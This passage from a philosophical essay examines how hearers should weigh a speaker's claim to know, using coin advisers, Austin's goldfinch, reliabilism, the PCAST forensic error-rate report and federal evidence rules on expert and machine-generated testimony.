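Herbert objects to monitoring on different grounds. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and Herbert argues that they have no reason to require monitoring. Most speakers tell the truth, because people resent liars and stop helping them, and because most speakers would feel guilty about lying. A blindfolded person who picks from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones will usually pick a red one without inspecting any. In the same way, someone who believes everything she hears from mostly truthful people will usually believe truths.

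Experiments on lie detection support him. In a typical experiment, students watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge who is telling the truth. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of several hundred samples in 2006 and found an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. People correctly classified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

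Timothy Levine and colleagues (1999) showed that how accurately people judge honesty depends heavily on the proportion of honest statements they hear. They had two students record six true and six false statements, and made sequences in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the statements were honest. Viewers judged most accurately when most statements were honest, as expected of people inclined to believe what they hear. Michaelian concludes that if enough speakers are honest for monitoring to be reliable, blind trust is reliable too.

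A hearer gains little by judging from manner, going by Bond and DePaulo's averages. Suppose 900 of 1,000 statements are honest. If she believes only speakers who seem honest, she accepts 549 honest statements and 53 lies, and rejects 351 honest statements. About 91% of what she accepts is honest, compared with 90% if she believed everybody.

Fricker can fairly reply that monitoring also includes comparing a claim with what the hearer already knows, which viewers of a stranger's video can rarely do. Herbert accepts that the experiments do not count against this kind of checking. Such checking also seems closer to how people catch liars. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a lie, most described information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie.

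The larger weakness in Herbert's argument is the inference from a speaker's honesty to the truth of what they say. Both advisers are honest, but 70% of their verdicts on the batch of hard coins are wrong, so a hearer who trusted them blindly would form mostly false beliefs. The argument works best for everyday matters, on which Fricker already lets hearers presume competence. It does not remove her demand for evidence about a speaker's competence on difficult matters.

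Herbert also considers the reply that monitoring makes beliefs *more* reliable, even if they would be reliable enough without it. He imagines a time when anyone can buy spectacles that let them see better than they could with the naked eye. People who don't wear them would still know what they saw, so he concludes that knowledge requires a good method, not the best one available. He may be right about knowledge, but the woman has to decide what to pay. A coin that is worth £1,000 if genuine and nothing if forged is worth £970 to her on average when the sparing adviser says "I know", but only £720 when the confident one says it, even if a reliabilist would call both men reliable.

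### What a novice can find out about an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could decide between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best of these, because novices can sometimes check claims they could never have made themselves. For example, someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens when an astronomer said it would. No such public event settles the question about the coin, so if nobody has tested the advisers' verdicts, the woman has only the other four kinds of evidence.

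She will usually be unable to judge the arguments directly. If one adviser says that the lettering is too shallow for a coin of that date, she doesn't know whether this is true or whether it matters. Goldman suggests that she can still notice who answers the other's objections and who avoids them. He admits that a quick, smooth reply may show only a polished style. An overconfident adviser could do well by this standard, since he has fewer doubts to slow him down.

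The agreement of other experts can be strong evidence if they reached their opinions separately. Suppose half the coins are genuine, and each adviser correctly identifies 70% of the genuine coins and 70% of the forged ones. If three advisers who make their mistakes independently all call a coin genuine, the probability that it is rises from 50% to about 93%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, it rises to 70%. In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever he says, so the agreement of even a thousand of them adds no evidence. The woman may find it hard to tell whether her advisers' opinions are independent, because advisers who trained together or read the same handbook can share a mistake without consulting each other.

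Credentials, which for Goldman include other experts' assessments of a person's competence, show that someone has done some checking. But they may be old or cover a different kind of coin, and the woman has to trust whoever awarded them. They are also better evidence of an adviser's base accuracy than of how much his confidence means. Suppose a diploma justifies raising her estimate of an adviser's base accuracy from 70% to 85%, while his habits in saying "I know" stay the same. His "I know" then raises the probability that he is right from 85% to only 86% if he is like the confident adviser, but to 99% if he is like the sparing one. The diploma is a good reason to take his verdict more seriously, but unless the examiners recorded how sure he was of each answer, she still can't tell how much his "I know" adds.

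An adviser's interests are often the easiest of the four to discover. If he has a stake in the sale, the hearer should discount what he says, even if he is sincere, because people can persuade themselves of what suits them. An adviser with no stake may still be overconfident.

These kinds of evidence mainly show the hearer an adviser's honesty and base accuracy, which justifies some trust in his verdict. None of them measures his likelihood ratio, so they justify very little extra trust in his confidence.

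### How hearers respond to confidence

Hearers often give confidence extra weight anyway. Mercier (2017) argues from experimental evidence that people are less gullible than commonly thought. They compare messages with what they already believe, assess arguments, and adjust their trust to a source's competence and goodwill. But they can adjust their trust only to what they find out about the source, and several experiments suggest that they treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn otherwise.

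In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and colleagues reported two experiments in which people judged witnesses after learning of a mistake in their testimony. The mistake damaged the credibility of witnesses who had been confident about it more than that of witnesses who had been unsure. The less confident witness could then seem more credible than the confident one.

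This is a sensible response, as the coin advisers show. Suppose the woman thinks an adviser is equally likely to be like the confident man or the sparing one, so his "I know" has an 80% chance of being right. She then learns that he was wrong about one coin. If he had said "I know" about it, she should become about 94% sure that he is like the confident man, who makes such mistakes 16 times as often. His next "I know" then has only a 73% chance of being right. If he had not said "I know" about it, his next one has an 89% chance of being right, because the sparing adviser is much more likely not to have said it. So if a speaker admitted doubt about something he got wrong, that can be a good reason to trust him more when he expresses no doubt.

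In a later study (2011), Tenney and colleagues compared adults with children aged five and six. Both groups considered an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only the adults marked informants down for poor calibration. Adults who had to do a second task at the same time did this less well. This makes it doubtful that people monitor for overconfidence automatically, in the way that Fricker and Goldberg think they monitor for other signs of untrustworthiness.

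Sunita Sah, Don Moore and MacCoun examined the more common situation, in which mistakes are hard to discover, in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). In their first study, people could see how accurate their advisers had been, and gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident but inaccurate. In the second, this information was unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance data when he was more confident. An overconfident adviser can therefore discourage people from checking the record that would expose him, without meaning to deceive anyone.

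Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem with AI systems in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to express more or less certainty, according to the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the overestimate may not hold for current ones.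 But the result suggests that readers respond to expressions of doubt, and that without them they may rely on something as uninformative as length.

Ordinary monitoring is therefore mainly a search for dishonesty, and people are not very good at detecting dishonesty from manner alone. Fricker herself observed that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, while honest error is harder to see. Other philosophers have expected manner to reveal more. *Deception detection research* quotes Jennifer Lackey's claim that adults have ample evidence that nervousness, lack of eye contact and confused behaviour are signs of incompetence as well as insincerity. An overconfident adviser may show none of these signs, because he believes what he is saying. A hearer who looks for them may trust him more than a careful adviser who pauses to think.

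Hearers can detect overconfidence by comparing confident claims with the facts, and a small test may be enough. Suppose the woman sends a laboratory ten coins about which an adviser said "I know". If each adviser's mistakes are independent, the sparing adviser has about a 70% chance of being right about all ten, and the confident one has about a 4% chance.

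## The third view: the weight comes from stated grounds and error conditions

Sending ten coins to a laboratory takes time and money, and the woman may need to know about a single coin today. She can still ask the adviser, "How do you know?" Some philosophers think his answer should largely decide how much weight she gives his claim. A useful answer includes his grounds and often an error condition, such as "unless it is one of the recent cast copies".

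### Austin's goldfinch

Austin discussed this question in *Other Minds*, using the example of someone who says there is a goldfinch in the garden. He noticed that people answer "How do you know?" in two ways. Some describe their position to know, meaning the training and opportunity that allowed them to learn the fact. A man who says there is a bittern nearby may explain that he grew up in the fens and has just heard it. Others describe their evidence, such as the bittern's booming call or the goldfinch's red head.

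A hearer can challenge each answer in a different way. She can question whether the speaker was in a position to know, by saying that he never learned to tell small British birds apart or that he was too far away to see. She can question his evidence by saying that a red head is not enough, because woodpeckers have red heads too. Either challenge can leave her without a good reason to believe that the bird is a goldfinch, even though neither shows that it isn't one.

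Some answers sound like evidence but only indicate that the speaker was in a position to judge. *PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, gives the example of a person who says he knows a colour is magenta because it looks magenta. He may only be reporting that he has looked at it and can recognise magenta. Similarly, an adviser who says "It looks genuine to me" has told the woman that he has examined the coin, but he hasn't named any feature she could check herself.

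Austin thought these challenges had a limit. Anyone who says "That's not enough" must be able to say what is missing, for example the markings around the goldfinch's eye. The speaker's evidence must leave no room for the bird to be something else, but only "within reason, and for present intents and purposes". It need not show that the bird isn't stuffed, unless somebody has a special reason to suspect that it is. Austin complained that philosophers ask "Is it a real table?" without saying what might be wrong with it. He compared them to a conjurer who asks an audience member to confirm that a hat is ordinary when the volunteer has no idea what to look for.

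Longworth (2017), in *J. L. Austin*, sets out a puzzle about this limit. Someone who knows that the bird is a goldfinch can deduce that it isn't stuffed, yet Austin allows that they may be unable to show this. Longworth suggests that they may still know it, even if they can show it only by appealing to their knowledge that the bird is a goldfinch. Longworth (2016), in *Enough is Enough*, also argues that Austin was describing only a necessary condition for knowledge, so someone can have enough evidence in Austin's sense and still not know.

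The speaker's evidence therefore does not protect a hearer from the mistakes he has not excluded, so she has to consider how common they are. If one apparent goldfinch in 10,000 is stuffed, she can ignore the possibility. The MIT notes compare Austin's idea with "relevant alternatives" theories, on which knowing something requires ruling out only the possibilities that matter in the circumstances. In Fred Dretske's well-known example, an ordinary zoo visitor can ignore the possibility that an apparent zebra is a painted mule. The woman cannot ignore forgeries if half the coins in her box are forged. She then has a special reason to suspect every coin, and evidence that a good forgery would also provide is not enough.

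Austin's limit works less well for hearers who know little about the subject. Someone who doesn't know that woodpeckers also have red heads has no reason to object to "from its red head". The woman knows just as little about coins, so she may accept poor evidence because she can't think of what else the coin might be. An adviser who adds "unless it is a cast copy" gives her the special reason for doubt that she lacked.

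### Wittgenstein on showing that someone knows

Austin thought that people who say "I know" give others their word, but Wittgenstein (1969), in *On Certainty*, called the phrase only an assurance that the speaker can't be mistaken. He held that someone still has to establish this objectively. He thought that witnesses in court could say "I am certain" instead of "I know" throughout their testimony, and he imagined a court that forbade them to say "I know". Such a court would lose very little, because it could still ask a witness where she was standing and whether the street lamp was on. Her answers would help a jury more than her choice between "I know" and "I am certain".

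Wittgenstein did not expect speakers to exclude every imaginable mistake, though he may sound stricter than Austin because he wanted someone to show that no mistake was possible. He thought a reasonable person would not doubt a man who says he knows that his hand is there because he is looking at it. He observed that "I know" often means "I have the proper grounds for my statement". P. M. S. Hacker's new translation, Wittgenstein (2025), *Über Gewißheit / On Certainty*, has "reasons" instead of "grounds". The difference is small here, because people can give their position as a reason too, as when one of Austin's speakers says he ought to know because he was standing only a couple of yards away.

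Wittgenstein added that the hearer must be able to imagine how a person might know something of the kind. The woman can use this as a quick test. She can imagine how an adviser might know that a coin is silver. But if he says he knows which soldier first spent it, she probably can't imagine how anyone could know that, and she should ask him to explain before she relies on the rest of what he says.

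### Craig's good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig offered an explanation of why people look for such grounds. *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) describes his approach as building a simplified model. Craig imagined a small community whose members cooperate, talk face to face and depend on one another for information. They need to pick out good informants, and he suggested that the concept of knowledge developed from that need.

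A villager who wants to know whether a tiger is coming can't wait to find out whose warnings are usually right. She looks for a neighbour with a property she can detect that correlates closely with being right, such as being at the top of a tree. If she doubts that people can see farther from up there, she can climb the tree herself. She doesn't need a record of the neighbour's earlier warnings, but she must still assume that he is honest and can recognise a tiger.

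Confidence is also easy to detect, but the woman has no comparable way to confirm that an adviser is more likely to be right when he is confident. Craig's list of a good informant's features includes being likely enough to be right for the inquirer's needs and, separately, being able to make her believe him. Saying "I know" may make an adviser more convincing without making him more likely to be right.

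As the community grows, its members recommend informants to one another, and a recommendation itself becomes an indicator. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, discusses Jonathan Dancy's worry that the recommender may be worse at spotting good informants than the recipient. MacBain replies that recommending an informant certifies that he meets a standard high enough for anybody's needs. The worry remains, because a poor judge can give the same certification as a good one. The woman would do better to ask the recommender what he noticed. If he says that the adviser compares every coin with a reference collection, she can check whether that is true.

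Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information, because an informant understands what the inquirer is trying to do. A thermometer would be a mere source, and it can't show when it is hanging in the sun. Its manufacturer can print the conditions for its use on the box but can't fit them to each user's decision. An adviser who knows that the woman is about to pay £1,000 can fit his error conditions to her decision by telling her which copies fool people at that price.

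### A birdwatcher in good light and at dusk

Suppose a birdwatcher is right about 98% of the goldfinches he reports in good light and 60% of those he reports at dusk. He tells a friend that he has seen one. She doesn't know when he saw it, and thinks good light and dusk equally likely, so for her the probability that he is right is

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79

The probability rises to 0.98 if she learns that the light was good and falls to 0.60 if she learns that it was dusk. He may have said "I know" in the same tone in both cases. Knowing about the light lets her compare his claim only with sightings he made in similar conditions, rather than with all his sightings.

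Asking about the light lets her treat the birdwatcher's reports differently depending on the light, though it doesn't make him more accurate. She will end up at 0.98 half the time and 0.60 the other half, which still averages 0.79. Suppose she will make a long drive to see a bird only if the probability is at least 90%. Without asking, she never goes, but if she asks, she makes the drive for half of his reports, and 98% of those are correct.

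The birdwatcher can help by stating an error condition, such as "It was a goldfinch, unless it was already dusk." His friend can use this without knowing anything about goldfinches, because she can compare the time of the sighting with the time of sunset. If he had said only "It was probably a goldfinch", she would have learned that he was less sure, but not what to check.

Grounds can replace only part of a record, because the figures of 98% and 60% have to come from one. If nobody has tested the birdwatcher, his friend can learn from his answer that he saw the bird in good light, and she can reasonably assume that he is more reliable then than at dusk, but she can't learn how much more. If tests had shown that other birdwatchers with his training were right 95% of the time in good light, she would have reason to expect about the same from him. She couldn't tell from his confidence alone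 which group of birdwatchers to compare him with.

She could also keep narrowing the comparison. Craig argued, in a passage MacBain quotes, that whatever a hearer knows about a speaker and his circumstances, she could always learn something that would significantly lower her estimate. Suppose nine in ten of the birdwatcher's good-light reports concern nearby birds, and he is right about all of them. The rest concern distant birds, and he is right about 80% of those. He is right 98% of the time in good light, but if this goldfinch was far away, the probability that he is right is only 80%.

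She can't ask about everything. Austin's limit suggests that she can stop when she has no special reason to suspect a further difference that would change her decision. The birdwatcher can help her here too, because he probably knows better than she does whether distance matters. But he can warn her only about sources of error he knows about. A coin adviser who has never heard of a new kind of cast copy will not mention it, and he is likely to be overconfident when he judges one.

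### Fluent speakers and false grounds

Stated grounds are also testimony, so a hearer may have no more reason to believe them than the original claim. Suppose the birdwatcher always says "The light was good" when it was, but also says so 30% of the time at dusk. When he says it, the probability that the light was good rises from 0.50 to 0.77. If he is no more likely to be wrong about the bird when he misreports the light, the probability that he is right about the bird rises from 0.79 to 0.89. If he says "The light was good" every time, that second probability stays at 0.79. His friend can reach 0.98 only by confirming the time herself.

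The woman therefore needs to separate the grounds she can check from those she can't. An adviser might tell her that the coin weighs what a coin of its type should weigh, or that it has the true spirit of its period. She can weigh the coin, but she can't test the remark about its spirit, which a fluent speaker could make just as easily about a forgery.

Suppose an adviser is right about 70% of coins and offers impressive grounds for 90% of his correct verdicts and 85% of his mistaken ones. Hearing impressive grounds then raises the probability that he is right only from 0.70 to 0.71. Now suppose she checks his grounds, and they pass for 80% of his correct verdicts and 10% of his mistaken ones. When they pass, the probability rises to 0.95.

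People do not always make this distinction. In Steyvers's experiments, the mere length of an explanation swayed readers. A user who asks a language model about a coin would learn more from a catalogue number she could look up than from another paragraph of explanation.

A true ground may give a claim very little support, so its strength needs checking as well as its truth. Suppose half the coins are genuine and 95% of the genuine ones have the right weight. If only 20% of forgeries also have the right weight, finding that a coin has it raises the probability that the coin is genuine from 50% to 83%. If 90% of forgeries have it, the probability rises to only 51%. The adviser may have reported the weight correctly in both cases. Austin's reply, "That's not enough", would be justified in the second case, but a novice like Goldman's may not know enough to make it.

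She can, however, take the adviser's grounds to a second specialist, who can tell her whether forgers usually get the weight right without having to meet the adviser or see the coin. If the adviser had said only "I know", the specialist would have had nothing to criticise. She will still be trusting the specialist and the scales, as Coady would point out, but she can test the scales with a known weight.

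Weighing the coin herself protects her against a careless measurement or a lie. But if the adviser called the coin genuine because of its weight, she has only confirmed his evidence without adding an independent sign that the coin is genuine.

### Skill without stated grounds

Many skilled people can't say how they recognise things. Austin pointed out that nearly everybody knows the smell of tar, but few can describe it except as the smell of tar. Some people can identify vintages of port, makes of car seen from behind, or clothes from different fashion houses, but can say only that they tell "by the taste" or "from the cut". Austin thought this unsurprising, because languages have few words for the enormous number of features people can recognise.

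For this reason he distinguished between knowing a goldfinch "from its red head" and knowing it "because it has a red head". A speaker who says "because" implies that he needed to notice only that the head was red, and so that no other small British bird has a red head of any kind. A hearer can refute him by finding one that does. A speaker who says "from" claims only that something about this red head lets him recognise goldfinches, and he may be right even if he can't describe what it is. That makes his answer safer, but it gives the hearer much less to check.

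A hearer who insists that people explain their grounds may favour articulate people over skilled ones. Suppose one taster identifies 95% of ports correctly but can't explain how, while another explains eloquently but identifies only 70%. A hearer who chooses between them by their explanations will choose the worse taster. Even a sincere explanation may not help her, since people can be wrong about what their judgments were based on.

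A taster who can't describe his evidence can usually still explain why he is in a position to know. He might say that he has worked for a port shipper for thirty years and drank this vintage last week, and a listener may be able to confirm both. He can often state error conditions too, such as that he can't judge port when he has a cold. A listener who knows nothing about port can still notice whether he is coughing.

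He may also know what sort of doubt he has. Austin described people who hesitate because they can't match a taste with anything they remember, and others who can't quite make out the taste. If the taster's memory is the problem, she can give him a labelled glass for comparison, and if the taste is unclear, he can try it again more carefully. He could also make a rougher claim, since Austin observed that people tend to be surer of rough descriptions than precise ones. A taster who hesitates over the year may be quite sure of the decade, which may be all she needs.

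These replies allow for a good deal of skill that people can't explain, but experience is a good ground only if it has taught the speaker to be right. A taster who reads the label after each guess can learn from his mistakes, while a coin adviser could give verdicts for thirty years that nobody tested and learn very little about his own. If a taster's history doesn't settle the matter, the hearer can pour him twenty unlabelled glasses of port. If he names eighteen correctly, she has good reason to believe him about similar ports, even though neither can say how he does it.

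## The fourth view: only measured error rates give confidence weight

The listener who tests the taster with twenty unlabelled glasses trusts him because of his score, and she would have the same reason to trust him if he had never mentioned his thirty years with the shipper. Defenders of the fourth view think hearers should judge every claim to knowledge by the speaker's measured accuracy, however honest or experienced the speaker is.

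### Process reliabilism

This view draws on process reliabilism, the theory Herbert used against monitoring, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman set out the theory in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" He noticed that people consider beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, and justified when they come from clear sight, good memory or sound reasoning. His explanation was that the first group of processes often leads to error, while the second mostly leads to the truth.

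The theory explains how the taster can be justified in naming a port he can't describe, and how a small child can be justified in believing there is a dog in front of her although she has never thought about whether her eyes are reliable.

But Goldman's theory concerns how reliable a process is, whether or not anyone has measured it. If the sparing coin adviser is right 97% of the time when he says "I know", his belief can be justified even if no laboratory has tested his coins. The woman can't use that fact, because for all she knows he is like the confident adviser. Defenders of the fourth view therefore add that a hearer needs evidence of reliability, and that only measurement can supply it. Reliabilism alone does not support this addition, which depends on the claim that people's other ways of judging reliability are too poor to use.

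### Computers that nobody can follow

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended reliabilism to computer simulations in "Grounds for Trust" (2018). A simulation may involve more steps than any human could check, a condition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A researcher then can't defend the result by tracing it back through the calculation. Durán and Formanek argued that she can still be justified in believing it if the simulation is a reliable process, a position they called computational reliabilism.

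They named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match real-world measurements. They can change its assumptions slightly to see whether the result survives. They can also look at the track record of similar simulations and consult experts. This is more permissive than the fourth view, because some of these sources produce no error rate. An expert who vouches for a simulation, for example, may be as overconfident as a coin adviser.

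Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the idea to medical AI. They argued that doctors can be justified in relying on an algorithm that nobody can explain if there is good evidence that it is reliable. On the strict version of this view, a patient should ask how often the algorithm has been wrong about cases like hers and ignore the confidence it reports.

### Which error rate?

The phrase "cases like hers" raises what philosophers call the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of it in 1998. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. We can describe what she did as using her eyesight, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or identifying a nearby maple in good light. All three descriptions are accurate, but each picks out a type of process with a different error rate.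 Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists have no principled way to say which rate determines whether her belief is justified.

The woman with the coins would face the same problem even if her adviser had a long record. Suppose a laboratory has checked 1,000 of his verdicts and found 700 correct. Two hundred of the 1,000 were about Roman coins, and he was right about 180 of them. Forty of the Roman coins were badly worn, and he was right about only 24 of those. He now tells her that a badly worn Roman coin is genuine. His measured accuracy is 70%, 90% or 60%, depending on whether she counts all his coins, his Roman coins or his worn Roman coins.

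The narrowest class seems best here because wear makes coins harder to judge. But she could keep narrowing it, first to worn Roman coins that he examined on a Tuesday and eventually to this coin alone, for which his accuracy is either 100% or 0%. Narrower classes also contain fewer tests, so their rates are less certain. To decide where to stop, she must judge which differences matter. Nobody has measured the error rate of that judgment, so even a strict defender of the fourth view relies on something unmeasured.

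Michael Bishop has replied that everyone faces this problem. A hearer who relies on stated grounds has to decide whether a sighting "in good light" is specific enough, just as the birdwatcher's friend did. That seems right, so the problem is no reason to prefer stated grounds to measured rates. But it shows that an error rate is of little use without a description of the cases it was measured on.

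### Daubert, Joiner and Rule 702

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid before letting a jury hear the testimony. It suggested they consider whether the theory or technique has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it. The Court called the inquiry flexible, so a judge may count an unknown error rate against a method without excluding it.

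In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with huge doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"). An expert can cite real data and still give only his word that they support his conclusion. The woman has the same problem when an adviser reports a coin's weight correctly but only asserts that the weight shows it is genuine.

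Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that expert testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts such rules, explains a 2023 change to the rule. Many courts had been leaving these requirements to juries, as questions about how much weight the testimony deserved. The rule now explicitly requires the party offering an expert to show the judge that the requirements are more likely than not met.

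Rule 702 does not mention error rates, and it allows experts to rely on experience. According to an official note from 2000, an expert who does so must explain how his experience leads to his conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. This requirement concerns how he knows more than how often he has been wrong.

### PCAST on confidence and experience

In September 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, argued for a much stricter standard. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, covers methods in which an examiner compares two samples, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene and one from a suspect, and judges whether they have the same source. PCAST wrote that an expert's confidence is "no substitute for error rates estimated from relevant studies", and said the same about agreement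 among practitioners.

For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies. In these studies, many examiners judge many pairs of samples whose true sources the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes. The researchers don't need to know how the examiners decide. These studies turn Goldman's idea into an experiment and add a measurement that his theory does not require.

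PCAST argues against relying on experience because casework rarely reveals the right answer. An examiner who wrongly declares a match may never find out, so he can't learn from the mistake or count it. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the FBI made one error in every 11 million cases, because the agency knew of only one mistake. FBI scientists later ran tests and found roughly one false match in several hundred comparisons of prints from different people. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since many cases involve prints that really do match. But even if only one comparison in a hundred involved prints from different people, the measured rate would imply about 180 false matches in 11 million comparisons.

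The one well-known mistake came after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, when an FBI examiner concluded with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, and it turned out to be wrong. Reviewers blamed the error partly on confirmation bias. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from Spain, and he reinterpreted five of them after seeing Mayfield's prints. His certainty may have grown as he found more similarities, some of which were not really there.

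PCAST also found confidence built into the definition of a match. A theory published by an association of firearms examiners in 2011 lets an examiner conclude that the same tool made two marks if they are in "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient when the chance that another tool made the mark is so remote that it is considered a "practical impossibility". PCAST called this circular. The FBI Laboratory responded by defining practical impossibility as the certainty that comes from finding enough agreement between the marks, which did not remove the circularity. Judge Catharine Easterly, whom PCAST quotes, compared an examiner's statement of certainty about such marks to "the vision of a psychic".

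### Fingerprints and bite marks

Fingerprint comparison passed PCAST's test. In the main study, published in 2011, FBI scientists and their collaborators gave each of 169 examiners 100 pairs of prints. They made the task hard by searching a database of 58 million prints for lookalikes. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people, or 1 in 604. PCAST said that, allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. It thought juries should hear the higher rate, because underestimating the risk of a false match is worse than overestimating it.

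A study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher rate of 1 in 24, which could be as high as 1 in 18. PCAST warned that problems with the studies may explain part of the difference. Still, both studies tested fingerprint comparison and their rates differed by a factor of 25, so the generality problem matters in practice for juries. To address it, PCAST said an examiner should show that the print in the case is similar in quality to those in the studies.

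The two rates can lead to very different conclusions. In the FBI study, examiners correctly declared a match for 92.5% of pairs from the same person, and the figures here assume that the Miami-Dade examiners did so equally often. If the other evidence makes a juror think the print is equally likely to be the suspect's or someone else's, a declared match raises the probability that it is his to 99.8% at the FBI rate and about 96% at the Miami-Dade rate. If the other evidence gives only a 1% chance that the print is his, a match raises it to about 85% at the FBI rate but only 18% at the Miami-Dade rate.

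Bite-mark comparison had high error rates when tested. In a 2010 study, examiners compared photographs of bite marks with the teeth of three people and could answer that none of them was the biter. When the biter was somebody else, board-certified examiners blamed one of the three in 17% of cases. An earlier study had found a false-positive rate of about 16%.

When 38 bite-mark examiners studied photographs of 100 injuries, they agreed unanimously in only 4 cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. In an Australian study, the most experienced practitioners tended to disagree most widely. One participant said of an image, "I know from experience that that's teeth". Another doubted that the same image showed a bite mark, because they had never seen anything like it. Both appealed to experience, and someone who heard only their statements could not have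 known which to believe.

PCAST required more than a low error rate. It found one well-designed study of examiners who match bullets and cartridge cases to a particular gun, and their false-positive rate was 1 in 66. That is lower than the Miami-Dade rate for fingerprints, but PCAST still declined to call the method valid because nobody had repeated the study.

PCAST also wanted evidence about the individual examiner, since a method's average error rate may differ from the examiner's own. But examiners usually know when they are being tested and may take more care. The head of America's leading testing company also admitted that "easy tests are favored by the community". PCAST recommended slipping test samples into ordinary casework, just as airport security agencies send fake weapons through the scanners.

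The error rates PCAST reported do not separate examiners' confident matches from their hesitant ones, so they show how much weight "It is a match" deserves but not how much "I am certain" adds. PCAST said experts should never claim certainty in court. That is sensible while nobody knows whether an examiner's certainty makes a match more likely to be correct, but the rule would waste information if it does.

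### The Justice Department's objections

The Department of Justice attacked PCAST's conclusions on the day they appeared. It claimed that PCAST had ignored "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria, and that this discredited its work as a thorough evaluation. In an addendum the following January, PCAST (2017) reported that it had asked for those studies and received replies from 26 parties, who cited more than 400 papers. PCAST had already reviewed the vast majority of them. In late December the Department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

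A more interesting objection uses the generality problem to argue that examiners need not report a general error rate, because nobody can know the rate in the particular case. PCAST found this view behind the Department's proposed guidelines on expert testimony. It replied that doctors report the error rates of medical tests even though no rate perfectly fits an individual patient. The reply is convincing because jurors who hear no rate will still estimate one, and those who have heard for years that fingerprints are infallible may assume it is zero.

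Other critics told PCAST that training, professional standards and research into how much fingerprints or hairs vary could also show that a method was reliable. PCAST answered that these things were valuable, but that testing was the only way to establish reliability and none of its critics had named another way. In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department still denied that black-box studies are the only way to establish a method's error rate.

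PCAST made a similar argument about programs that estimate whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that mixes DNA from several people. In a New York murder case, two of these programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave conflicting results on whether a sample contained a tiny amount of the defendant's DNA. STRmix's developer, John Buckleton, agreed that such programs need testing on different kinds of mixture. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, said his did not, because its mathematics made it impossible to implicate the wrong person. PCAST disagreed because the mathematics depends on assumptions about DNA samples, and those assumptions could be false. It accepted the best programs for mixtures of up to three people in which the suspect contributed at least 20% of the DNA, and thought there was too little evidence beyond that range.

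### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by having a technician who knows nothing about an AI system type in a question and give the court the answer. The federal rules committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to prevent this. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if it would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

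The committee held two hearings and took written comments until 16 February 2026. According to minutes attached to Furman's report, it received 59 comments by the deadline. Of these, 3 supported the draft without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. The agenda for the May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) mentions more than 70 written comments, which may include late ones. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert, and others thought it was premature.

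The Justice Department preferred to have no Rule 707, arguing that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing it. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and an AI tool that analyses those contents to infer relationships between people. She thought the copy might not need an expert but the inferences should be tested for reliability.

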